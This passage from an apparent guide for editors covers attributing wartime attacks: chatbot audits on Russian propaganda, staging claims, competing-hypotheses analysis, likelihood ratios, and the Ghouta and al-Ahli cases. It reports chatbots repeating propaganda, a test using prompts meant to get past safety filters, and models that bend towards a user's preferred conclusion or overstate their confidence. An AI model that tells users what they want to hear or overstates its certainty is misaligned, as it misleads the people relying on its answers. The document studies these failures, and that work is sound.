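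Live search can also make one source look like several. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The British think tank Demos tested how chatbots handled the foundation's claims. Miller (2026), who led the research, reports in *AI Manipulation* that the answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links on a network of sites that reinforced one another. A two-source rule doesn't protect a newsroom if software counts each web address as a separate source. An editor has to open the links and find out which first-hand observer, if any, each article relies on.

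It is less clear whether the sites were deliberately built to attract chatbots. Miller points out that 98 per cent of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, but common website plugins apply a similar setting by default. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions but disputes that Demos proved deliberate rigging. The objection is reasonable, though a false article misleads an editor who relies on it either way.

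### How often chatbots repeat propaganda

Several groups measured this in 2025 and 2026, but not all counted the same thing. The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, which tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network; The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives the breakdown. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, some of them NewsGuard's. In *Talking points*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) counted how often four chatbots cited Russian state sources, whether or not the answer was false. Demos tested five models in three languages on 50 of the foundation's narratives. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reports the results and the companies' replies. NPR's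 test was not limited to Russian falsehoods.

| Audit | Date | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, in The Decoder | Published March 2025 | 450 | 33.5% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it, 18.2% were inconclusive |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 416 | 5% supported the false claim, 8% referred to a Pravda site |
| Maristany de las Casas | Published October 2025 | 300 | 18% cited a Russian state-attributed source |
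| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien and Miller | Published 2026 | 3,000 | 16.6% served the propaganda, 30.9% discussed the topic without flagging the source, 52% rejected the claims |
| NPR | July 2026 | 180 | About three-quarters debunked the false story |

The 33.5 and 5 per cent figures come from tests with different prompts and scoring, so they do not necessarily conflict. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or coding scheme, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. Their own sample was small, with only 21 answers that supported a false claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst in that test, at 13.5 per cent, and all the models tested are now old.

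The wording of a prompt affects which sources appear in the answer. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to biased ones, and 24 per cent when the prompt demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. An investigator who asks for proof that the southern army hit the clinic is closer to the last group.

The Demos figures are probably pessimistic about the best current systems. The five models included GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, which are small models, although Miller calls all five "frontier". OpenAI objected that the version tested had been retired and was never the public ChatGPT. Even so, GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation as evidence that Ukraine was processing soldiers' bodies into meat, a claim any system should have flagged as suspect.

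The most relevant result for attribution is in the NPR test. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all the chatbots corrected the premise, and Gemini described the claim as Russian disinformation meant to deflect blame. That is a very good outcome, but NPR asked in mid-July, after fact-checks had appeared.

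A "data void" is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. Alyukov and colleagues think that data voids, not successful grooming, explain why chatbots cited the Pravda network. All 34 references to it came in response to narrow questions, many of which closely matched Pravda stories. That pattern does not separate the two explanations as cleanly as the researchers suggest, because a propagandist would also try to fill data voids. They acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially.

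They also argue that ordinary users rarely ask very specific questions about poorly covered subjects. But an investigator asks such questions the morning after an attack. The clinic explosion is a data void until a reliable source has written about it, and two governments are already publishing about it. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites without endorsing the false claim presented the sites as part of "conflicting reports", which may be enough for a party that wants to avoid blame.

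In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders tested whether chatbots would repeat sanctioned Russian outlets on request, not whether they could be deceived. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), the three chatbots summarised and quoted the outlets when asked, often without mentioning the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. Refusing would hamper investigators who need to read what the other side claims, so clearly labelling the source seems more useful than blocking it.

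### When staging explains everything

An accusation of staging is also an easy way to discredit genuine evidence. Waters describes a long campaign that portrayed the White Helmets as terrorists and blamed them for the Syrian government's chemical attacks. The campaign made it harder for them to raise money and helped present rescue workers as legitimate targets.

Accusations of fakery can themselves be staged. Early in the war in Ukraine, ProPublica reported on Russian-language videos that claimed to debunk Ukrainian fakes by setting them beside the older footage they had supposedly copied. Researchers found no trace of the fakes before the debunkings, and the metadata of two of the videos suggested that their makers had duplicated the older footage themselves. Patrick Warren of Clemson University thought the aim was to make Russian speakers suspicious of pictures of destroyed Russian vehicles.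 If someone claims to have caught a fake in circulation, there should be copies that predate the claim.

A claim of staging is harder to test when no evidence could count against it. Suppose the southern government says that the clinic strike was a performance. If a resident filmed the missile, the government can say that the resident was an actor, and if nobody filmed it, that there was no missile. It can say that any bodies came from a morgue, or take a lack of bodies as proof that nobody died. The theory can be adjusted to fit any of these observations but predicts none of them, so none of them supports it.

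A claim of staging deserves weight only if it is specific about the kind of staging and roughly who did what and when, and if it implies evidence that a real attack would be unlikely to leave. Russia's accusation that Syrian rebels used bodies from morgues was specific enough to test. If it were true, investigators would expect to find autopsy cuts, or injuries that don't fit the supposed weapon. Pathologists found such cuts in the case of the roadside bomb in eastern Ukraine, in territory held by Russia's allies. Investigators reported nothing comparable at Douma.

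A theory of staging may reasonably change when evidence contradicts it, but each revision that adds people, equipment or luck should make the theory less believable. The theory that the Douma attack was staged became much more demanding once it had to include real chlorine.

Proof that somebody tampered with one item, such as the cylinder on the balcony at Douma, would not show that the attack was invented. If the bent fin came from a field two villages away, the editor can no longer use it to identify the weapon, but the clinic is still wrecked and the other two videos still have to be explained.

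## Weighing rival explanations and stating confidence

The editor now has at least three explanations that fit the wrecked clinic and the three videos. The northern air force may have bombed the clinic, a southern rocket may have fallen short, or someone may have set off explosives inside and planted the fin. Most people start with the explanation that seems most likely and then look for evidence that fits it. They usually find plenty, but much of it would fit the other explanations just as well.

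### Analysis of competing hypotheses

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book published by the CIA, sets out a procedure meant to break this habit, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). It starts with a list of every reasonable explanation, ideally drawn up by several people with different backgrounds. The analyst then lists the evidence, including assumptions and anything expected but missing, and puts it all in a table with one column per explanation.

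| Evidence | Northern airstrike | Southern rocket fell short | Explosives set off inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic is wrecked | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A streak of light precedes the flash | Fits | Fits | Hard to explain |
| The fin comes from a northern missile | Fits | Hard to explain, unless planted | Fits, if planted |
| No neighbour heard an aircraft | Slightly surprising | Fits | Fits |

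The analyst fills in the table row by row, rating how well each item of evidence fits each explanation. The first row has the same rating for every explanation, so the analyst can delete it. Heuer calls the power to tell explanations apart "diagnosticity", and this row has none. Next the analyst reads down the columns, looking for reasons to reject each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it ranks first, however much evidence supports the others. The analyst then rechecks the few items that decide the ranking, reports how likely each explanation is, and names future observations that would change the judgement.

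Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises keeping deception on the list of hypotheses even when nothing points to it, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. This is sensible as long as the analyst doesn't count the missing evidence as support for deception.

ACH is in American and British intelligence handbooks, but there is little evidence that it makes analysts more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable answer. They had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and the size of each tribe. Half of the analysts had just trained in ACH, and 36 per cent of them chose the right tribe, against 33 per cent of the others. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts took the size of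 the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones. Heuer's ACH procedure has no step for considering how likely each explanation was before the evidence came in, and the training seems to have drawn analysts' attention away from these prior likelihoods.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts not trained in ACH were slightly more accurate than those who were. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they summed to 100 per cent, and then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61 per cent. ACH is still useful as a record of what somebody considered and why. A language model might also be good at listing explanations, since people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. *Before the Action* (2026) tests 15 models on this task with 988 cases and lets them use ACH among other techniques.

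### Likelihood ratios

ACH sorts evidence into "fits" and "doesn't fit", but evidence usually fits several explanations to different degrees. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true. To update, the analyst multiplies the odds before the evidence by the ratio:

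new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 5 to 1 mean a probability of 5/6, or 83 per cent.

Suppose the editor starts at even odds between a northern and a southern weapon, and each of the three videos is five times as likely to look as it does if the north fired as if the south did. If the videos are independent, the odds that the north fired become 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1, or about 99 per cent. If all three come from one person's clip, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds are 5 to 1, or about 83 per cent.

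Even a small chance that the videos share a source greatly weakens the combined evidence. Suppose a given video would look this way half the time if the north fired and a tenth of the time if the south did, which gives the same ratio of 5. Three independent videos would then agree 12.5 per cent of the time if the north fired and 0.1 per cent of the time if it didn't. With a 10 per cent chance that they all come from one source, those figures become about 16 per cent and 1.1 per cent, and the combined ratio drops from 125 to about 15. The ratio drops because one misleading clip can easily circulate in three versions, while three separate people are very unlikely to be wrong in the same way. An hour spent finding out who filmed the videos is therefore probably more useful than a fourth video of unknown origin.

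The same arithmetic limits what a machine can contribute. Suppose a classifier tells northern fins from southern ones and is right 95 per cent of the time for each. It answers "northern" for 95 per cent of northern fins and 5 per cent of southern ones, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19. If the odds were even beforehand, the answer makes a northern fin 95 per cent likely. If the other evidence had put the chance at 1 in 20, the answer raises it to only 50 per cent. The software may display "99.9% match", but the ratio stays at 19 unless its developers have shown that answers with such high scores are wrong less often.

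Evidence can also help settle one question without helping to settle another. A northern fin in a man's hand favours a northern missile over a southern one, but someone trying to frame the north would also show a northern fin. If the fin is equally likely to turn up after a real northern strike and after a staged one, its likelihood ratio between them is 1. An editor who thought a real strike 20 times likelier than a staged one before seeing the fin should still think so afterwards. The same is true of most footage of damage and grief after a real explosion, however vivid it is. Only evidence that would have been hard to fake can change those odds.

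### The sarin attack on Ghouta

In the early hours of 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit opposition-held suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. Human Rights Watch's *Attacks on Ghouta* (2013) describes two sets of impacts 16 kilometres apart, in Eastern Ghouta around Zamalka and in Western Ghouta around Moadamiya. Western governments blamed the Syrian government, which blamed the rebels. Careful people using explicit probabilities have since reached opposite conclusions about who was responsible.

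UN inspectors were already in Damascus to look into earlier allegations. They confirmed that sarin had been used, and at two of the five impact sites they examined, they could estimate the direction the rocket had come from. The line from Moadamiya ran north-east, on a bearing of about 35 degrees, and the line from Ein Tarma, next to Zamalka, ran slightly north of west, on a bearing of about 285 degrees. Human Rights Watch extended both lines on a map and found that they crossed near a Republican Guard base on Mount Qassioun, about 9.5 kilometres from each site.

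The crossing was weaker evidence than it looked, because any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere. It matters only if both rockets came from the same place, and nothing showed that they had. The rockets were of different types. At 9.5 kilometres, an error of five degrees in one bearing also moves its line by more than 800 metres. The inspectors reported that people had been moving suspected munitions in Eastern Ghouta.

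The American government's public assessment of 30 August stated "high confidence" that the Syrian government was responsible. It cited satellite detections of rocket launches from government territory, intercepted communications and preparations by chemical weapons personnel, none of which outsiders could check. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee called government responsibility "highly likely".

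In January 2014 Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, disputed part of this case. The rockets that hit Zamalka were improvised 330-millimetre Volcanoes, which had a fat, blunt warhead on a small motor. Lloyd and Postol calculated a range of about two kilometres, too short to reach Zamalka from Qassioun or from most of the area on the American map. Åke Sellström, who led the UN inspectors, had already called two kilometres "a fair guess".

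Lloyd and Postol were probably right about the range. If so, the Volcano rockets could not have come from the Qassioun crossing, which casts serious doubt on the American map. But the short range doesn't show that rebels fired them. Eliot Higgins replied that government troops held positions between the districts of Jobar and Qaboun, within about two and a half kilometres of the impacts. The short range therefore moves the launch site from deep inside government territory to the front line, where either side could have fired.

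The other physical evidence concerns who had the weapons. Government forces appear with Volcanoes in many videos, and, as Bellingcat's *Attempts to Blame the Syrian Opposition for the August 21st Sarin Attacks* (2014) points out, anyone who blames the opposition has to explain how it came to use them. The usual explanation is that rebels captured them. The blog whoghouta (2013) notes that rebels had raided a government launch site at Qadam weeks earlier and could have taken rockets and a launcher there, but calls this "mere speculation".

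The inspectors also found hexamine, a compound that can soak up the acid left over from making sarin. Syria had declared a stock of it as part of its chemical weapons programme, and Sellström told an interviewer that "it is in their formula". Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons specialist, called it very damning evidence against the government. Whoghouta replies that hexamine doesn't prove government guilt, and the compound does have ordinary military uses, including in explosives. Those uses lower its likelihood ratio, but not to 1. In 2018 Reuters reported, from unnamed sources, that laboratories had matched chemical markers in the Ghouta samples to the stockpile Syria surrendered. Defenders of the opposition theory could answer that rebels had captured sarin too, but the theory becomes less likely with each additional item it requires them to have captured.

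Their best argument is that the government would have been reckless to gas a suburb three days after UN inspectors arrived and a year after President Obama had warned it not to, while the rebels stood to gain from an American intervention. Truthout also cited the journalist Seymour Hersh's report that American military intelligence had tracked a jihadist cell working on sarin, but conceded that this was far from definitive. On the other side, al-bab's *Denying the Obvious* starts from the facts that the area was under government fire, that the victims were on the rebels' side and that the government had admitted possessing chemical weapons. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Eastern and Western Ghouta Sarin Attack* (2020), written to support a criminal complaint, concludes that the evidence shows the government was responsible.

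### How the same evidence gave 96 per cent the other way

Rootclaim's *Who carried out the chemical attack in Ghouta on August 21, 2013?* (2020) puts the probability that the rebel group Liwa al-Islam did it at 96 per cent, or 24 to 1. Rootclaim is a website that sets starting odds on a disputed question and multiplies them by a ratio for each piece of evidence. People who share its conclusion rely heavily on flight paths reconstructed from photographs of the impacts, which they trace back to a field they place in rebel territory. They also cite videos that seem to show Liwa al-Islam fighters launching rockets like those used in the attack. Critics think the videos are probably fake, since nobody has established who filmed them.

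The invented figures below show how two analysts can agree on the starting odds and on motive but still reach opposite extremes. Each ratio compares the government with the opposition, and the table leaves out the disputed videos.

| Input | Analyst who blames the government | Analyst who blames the opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds (who could make and fire so much sarin) | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
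| Motive, with inspectors in town | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Volcano rockets | 10 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Chemistry of the sarin | 5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Flight paths traced to a rebel-held field | 1 to 1 | 1 to 96 |
| Result | 100 to 1 (99% government) | 1 to 24 (96% opposition) |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the last three inputs, above all the flight paths, which must favour the opposition by 96 to 1 for the second analyst to reach 96 per cent. That is too much for a reconstruction from photographs of bent metal. Suppose the method has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong result points to rebel ground half the time. The method would then point to rebel ground 5 per cent of the time if the government fired from its own territory, and 95 per cent of the time if the rebels fired from theirs. The ratio is therefore 19 to 1, which lowers the second analyst's probability for the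 opposition to 83 per cent. Accepting 10 to 1 for the rockets as well makes the two sides almost equally likely to be responsible, and accepting 5 to 1 for the chemistry then puts the government at 84 per cent.

The first analyst's 99 per cent has a weakness too. If the rebels could have seized both the chemicals and the rockets from one depot, the two pieces of evidence aren't independent, and multiplying their ratios overstates the case. But starting odds of 10 to 1 are arguably too low. The UN team estimated that one Volcano could hold more than 50 litres, and several hit Zamalka. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with its own chemical plant, made only a few litres of impure sarin for its attack on the Tokyo subway.

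The Syrian government is still much more likely to be responsible. Rootclaim's 96 per cent looks like a confident misattribution, but publishing the calculation was useful because critics can see which ratio to dispute. The American assessment did not give outsiders that opportunity.

### Rules for stating confidence

"High confidence" in the American assessment is an awkward technical term. After intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress required analysts to state their uncertainty properly. *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203, sets the rules that American analysts follow. It was issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive gives two sets of words for the same seven bands of probability and strongly discourages mixing them.

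| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The bands are wider than they look when expressed as odds. "Likely" runs from about 1.2 to 1 up to 4 to 1, and "almost certain" from 19 to 1 up to 99 to 1. On this scale, the 83 per cent from three copies of one video is "very likely", while the 99.2 per cent from three independent videos is just above the top band.

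Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true. Confidence describes how well supported that estimate is, including the quality and quantity of the sources. ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so the editor would write: "A northern missile very likely hit the clinic. We have low confidence in this judgement, because the videos may share one source." The directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, separate assumptions from evidence, and name indicators that would change the judgement.

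The distinction between probability and confidence is hard to apply. In a paper written with information up to April 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) complained that ICD 203 had never defined the confidence levels, that agencies used different criteria, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". Policymakers were also confused. The paper called it nonsensical to pair "almost certainly" with "low confidence", since weak sources ought to lower the probability as well. A workable reading is that confidence describes how far the probability might move if one more good piece of evidence arrived. An estimate of 83 per cent based on one unverified clip could change by tomorrow, whereas the same estimate based on years of investigation probably won't.

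In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages to express uncertainty in two of its main product lines, but later dropped them. An article published by the CIA describes the experiment. Percentages let readers check afterwards how often judgements made at 80 per cent came true, which is harder with an undefined "moderate confidence".

### Are language models calibrated?

A model's stated confidence is useful to an analyst only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its answers at 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them impossible to answer without having been somewhere in person. It graded each answer with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if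 right, 0 if wrong). A perfect score is 0, and guessing among four options while stating 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Larger models were consistently better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family.

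Newer, stronger models can still be badly overconfident on hard tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 62 per cent, but it settled about 10 per cent of them. Some of that gap comes from the selection, because choosing the problems that look easiest also picks out those whose difficulty the model has most underestimated. Attribution has a similar problem, since an editor is most likely to publish the answers a model sounds surest about.

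In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the probabilities that models gave for football matches broadly matched the results. Their most confident forecasts were right 73.1 per cent of the time and their least confident 49.8 per cent. But *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found every model it tested overconfident on yes-or-no forecasts and on dates, even though two were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. "Did the north fire?" is a yes-or-no question, and there is no long record of airstrikes with settled attribution to check a model's answers against. A model's stated confidence is therefore more useful for ranking leads than for choosing an ICD 203 band.

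Pressure from the user can also sway a model's answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 frontier models on data analysis. The models that were most accurate on neutral requests were often the most easily swayed by requests that pushed towards a conclusion. A newsroom that picks the model with the best benchmark score may therefore get one more likely to agree with the editor.

### Bias about who did it

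A model can also be biased about particular countries. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, wrote 61 scenarios of alleged war crimes and other violations, then swapped the names of the attacker and the victim while keeping every other fact the same. They ran 5,600 pairs through seven open-weight models and had another model score how unevenly each one treated the two versions, from 0 to 15. Every model treated real rivals such as Russia and Ukraine more unevenly than fictional or uncontested countries, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The differences were mostly in loaded wording and in how the models assigned responsibility. Some of the unevenness came from models that refused the task, or rejected the scenario as false, in only one of the two versions.

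These differences are modest on a 15-point scale, and the researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or down. In a related study of real events, *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave six models descriptions of 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon, half of them involving state forces. The models sorted each event into one of six types, such as a battle or violence against civilians, and the researchers compared the answers with those in ACLED, a widely used conflict database. The models didn't have to name the attacker, so the study measures how the attacker's identity affects how they classify the event.

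Muki and Owolabi emphasise that Llama was 36 percentage points less likely to apply the "violence against civilians" label in Nigeria when the actor was the state. That figure is misleading on its own because most of the gap must already be in the ACLED database. AfroConfliBERT, a model they trained on African conflict data, had a gap of 31 points while agreeing with ACLED 97 per cent of the time. A fairer measure counts only events that ACLED classes as violence against civilians. Mistral caught 22.5 percentage points fewer of these in Nigeria when the state was the attacker. In non-violent or other events, Llama was 17.7 points more likely to wrongly apply the label to a non-state group than to the state. The direction of the error varies, since AfroConfliBERT wrongly applied the label to the state more often in Cameroon.

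The models were sensitive to wording too. Adding "unprovoked" to a Nigerian event changed the label in 21 per cent of 114 trials, compared with 4 per cent for neutral changes. The paper's most striking figure, 67 per cent for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, comes from only six trials. All four general-purpose models in the study are small and now old, and stronger ones may well do better. But governments put words like "unprovoked" in press releases, so deleting such words before asking a model to classify an event is still worthwhile.

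### What a model's answer does to the analyst

An analyst who reads a model's answer may become surer without becoming more accurate. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and removed one key step from the AI's advice. In their second experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive the advice or not. Those who received it were afterwards more confident in both the AI and themselves. Across the two experiments, people who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

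An AI's explanations can increase misplaced confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people doing a hard task were right 37 per cent of the time unaided. Seeing the AI's prediction made them more accurate, but adding its explanation raised their confidence without further improving their accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the AI was wrong, showing raters its judgement and confidence score cut their odds of a correct answer by about 30 per cent compared with no help. Showing them its judgement with supporting evidence and reasoning cut those odds by about 54 per cent. The judgement alone had no statistically significant effect, which suggests that much of the harm comes from persuasive reasoning.

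The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), AI help made people considerably better at finding facts in long videos but hardly changed their confidence. Training may matter too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 US Army cadets at West Point identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. They were less prone to follow the algorithm blindly than 702 comparable members of the public from nine countries. The difference may come from military education or from the kind of person who applies to West Point. Cadets answering a 12-minute survey are also under much less pressure than officers in a war.

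In the hard-task study, people who were more confident before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to switch to it when it disagreed with them, with 42 per cent lower odds for each extra point of confidence. This helps only if the initial confidence was justified. The editor can guard against both deferring to a wrong chatbot and sticking to a wrong first view by writing down the odds for each explanation of the clinic attack before opening the chatbot, then changing them only for evidence that the chatbot has pointed to and somebody has checked.

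## When investigators disagree: the al-Ahli hospital explosion

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, something exploded in the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were camping on a lawn beside the car park. Gaza's health ministry counted 471 dead, the director of the hospital that took in the victims said about 250, and American officials estimated 100 to 300. News organisations, human rights groups and governments examined largely the same videos and photographs but came to different conclusions, and several had to correct what they had published.

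### From the first headlines to the corrections

The health ministry immediately blamed an Israeli airstrike. Pompilio and Wittes (2023), in *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected*, quote the *New York Times* headline that followed, "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say". The newspaper later changed "Israeli Strike" to "Strike" and then to "Blast". Because of a mistranslation, many early reports gave a toll of 500 dead, when the original figure had included the injured.

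About three and a half hours after the explosion, the Israeli military spokesman Daniel Hagari said that a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a militant group allied with Hamas, had hit the hospital. JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023) lists the evidence that the army released the next day: a diagram of the rocket's path, aerial footage, a clip from an Al Jazeera live broadcast, and a recording of what it said were two Hamas operatives discussing the misfire. President Biden, who was visiting Israel, said the blast appeared to be the work of "the other team".

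Hagari also said that "no craters can be identified" at the site. But one of the pictures he held up shows what looks like a crater, and Bellingcat's *Identifying Possible Crater from Gaza Hospital Blast* (2023) gives its coordinates. On 19 October another army spokesman acknowledged the crater and argued that an Israeli bomb would have made a much bigger one. This argument was better than the first, but the army had changed its description of the evidence without changing its conclusion.

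The Al Jazeera clip had the most influence. It shows a light climbing over the darkened city, turning and bursting, and then an explosion on the ground. On 18 October an army spokesman, Peter Lerner, held up a frame from it on CNN and said it showed "the rocket that fell into the hospital". Three days later, the Associated Press's *Rocket from Gaza appeared to go astray, likely caused deadly hospital explosion* (2023) described the light as a rocket from Gaza that broke up and probably dropped a piece on the hospital. Half a dozen experts agreed that this was the most likely scenario, though the agency warned that it had no definitive proof linking the break-up to the blast. CNN had drawn a similar conclusion, as Murphy, Polglase and colleagues acknowledge in the revised text of *Forensic analysis of images and videos suggests rocket caused Gaza hospital blast*.

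Hours after the AP analysis appeared, an analyst on X pointed to a livestream from Bat Yam, near Tel Aviv, 62 kilometres from the hospital. Al Jazeera's camera faced east across Gaza City, so a missile high above the Israeli border appeared to be over the city. The Bat Yam camera provided a second line of sight, and the two lines crossed far from the hospital. *Revisiting a key video used to assess the Gaza hospital blast*, by Xiong, Melwani and colleagues, credits two X users, ArchieIrving2 and OAlexanderDK, with first tracing the launch to Israel.

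The *New York Times* published the same finding on 24 October. According to DW's *Gaza hospital blast* (2023), the newspaper placed the mid-air explosion about two miles from the hospital but added that a failed Palestinian rocket "remains plausible" as the cause of the hospital blast. In November, CNN and the Associated Press also stopped using the clip as evidence, but both still concluded that a failed rocket was the most likely cause.

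News organisations' corrections in October concerned the first accusation against Israel, while those in November concerned Israel's best-known piece of evidence. On 23 October the *Times* published an editors' note admitting that its early coverage had "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas", and the BBC apologised for a correspondent who had speculated on air that only an Israeli strike could explain such a blast. *Le Monde* wrote two days later that it had not been cautious enough. Also on 23 October, Pompilio and Wittes criticised governments and UN bodies for not revising their statements, citing the AP and CNN analyses among others. The main piece of evidence in both analyses was in serious doubt within a day.

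On 26 November Human Rights Watch attributed the explosion to an apparent rocket-propelled munition of a kind that Palestinian armed groups commonly use, but said further investigation was needed to determine who launched it. In February 2024 Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Disinformation* used a three-dimensional reconstruction of the missile and the rockets to dispute Israel's account, but called the events at the hospital "inconclusive".

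Little has changed since then. Forensic Architecture's *When it Stopped Being a War* reconstructs the night of the explosion with Ghassan Abu-Sittah, a surgeon who was working in the hospital. His testimony is important evidence about the victims but can't show where the munition came from. A UN commission's 2024 report on Gaza's health facilities investigated attacks on four hospitals, not including al-Ahli, according to Medical Aid for Palestinians' *UN inquiry finds Israel's targeting of Gaza healthcare constitutes war crimes*. As far as the public record shows, nobody has produced a piece of the munition.

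### A fall of five kilometres

Forensic Architecture calculated that the missile in the Al Jazeera clip exploded 5 kilometres up and 5.7 kilometres from the hospital, and that the hospital blast followed 8 seconds later. Anyone can check whether debris could have covered the distance in that time. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from rest at height h lands after

t = √(2h/g)

seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For 5,000 metres, t is √(10,000/9.81), or about 32 seconds. Forensic Architecture gives 31.

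Even without air resistance, an object falls only about 314 metres in 8 seconds, so the estimated height would have to be 16 times too high for debris to land in time. The explosion might have thrown a fragment towards the hospital, but the fragment would have had to average more than 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, which is hardly credible for a piece heavy enough to dig the crater. In its first analysis, AP put the gap at about three seconds, which would make the link even less plausible.

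The calculation rules out debris from that mid-air explosion as the cause of the hospital blast. It doesn't rule out another Palestinian rocket that fell short without a camera tracking its fall, or an Israeli shell or missile that hit the car park. The Israeli origin of the missile in that explosion doesn't implicate Israel in the hospital blast either. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn ran a headline saying that a rocket from the Israeli town of Nahal Oz "struck ill-fated hospital", although the *Times* had found that the missile was never near it.

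### What the investigations found

| Question | AP, in Biesecker, in *New AP analysis of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion* | CNN, in Xiong and colleagues and Murphy and colleagues | Human Rights Watch | Forensic Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the Al Jazeera clip show? | A projectile from Israel, unrelated to the blast | A projectile probably from Israel, unlikely to be related | Probably an Israeli interceptor, too far away | An Israeli interceptor, too far away |
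| Where did the munition come from? | Rockets from Gaza were heading towards the hospital | Southwest if it was a rocket, northeast if artillery | Steep arrival, no direction given | Northeast, in its October 2023 analysis |
| What was it? | Most likely a failed rocket | Most likely a failed rocket | A rocket-propelled munition, type unknown | Not identified |
| Did leftover propellant feed the fire? | Probably | Probably | Probably, along with other fuel | Not from the 17 rockets it tracked |
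| Who fired it? | Most likely Palestinian militants | Most likely Palestinian militants | Not determined | Inconclusive |

All four now agree that the clip doesn't show the cause of the blast. The first three also agree that a large air-dropped bomb did not make the crater, and Forensic Architecture doesn't argue in its reconstruction that one did. Israel told *The Washington Post* that it had made no interceptions around that time, but a missile expert told CNN that the object's sharp turn and mid-air explosion matched those of an interceptor from Israel's Iron Dome air defence system.

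### Reading the crater and the sound

Dark marks fanned out from the crater towards the southwest, where trees were scorched and a lamppost had fallen. CNN's experts said a rocket from the southwest could have scorched the ground on its way in, whereas an artillery shell from the northeast would have thrown debris forwards. Investigators hoped to use the direction of fire to identify the weapon, but they could not infer that direction from the marks without already knowing the weapon.

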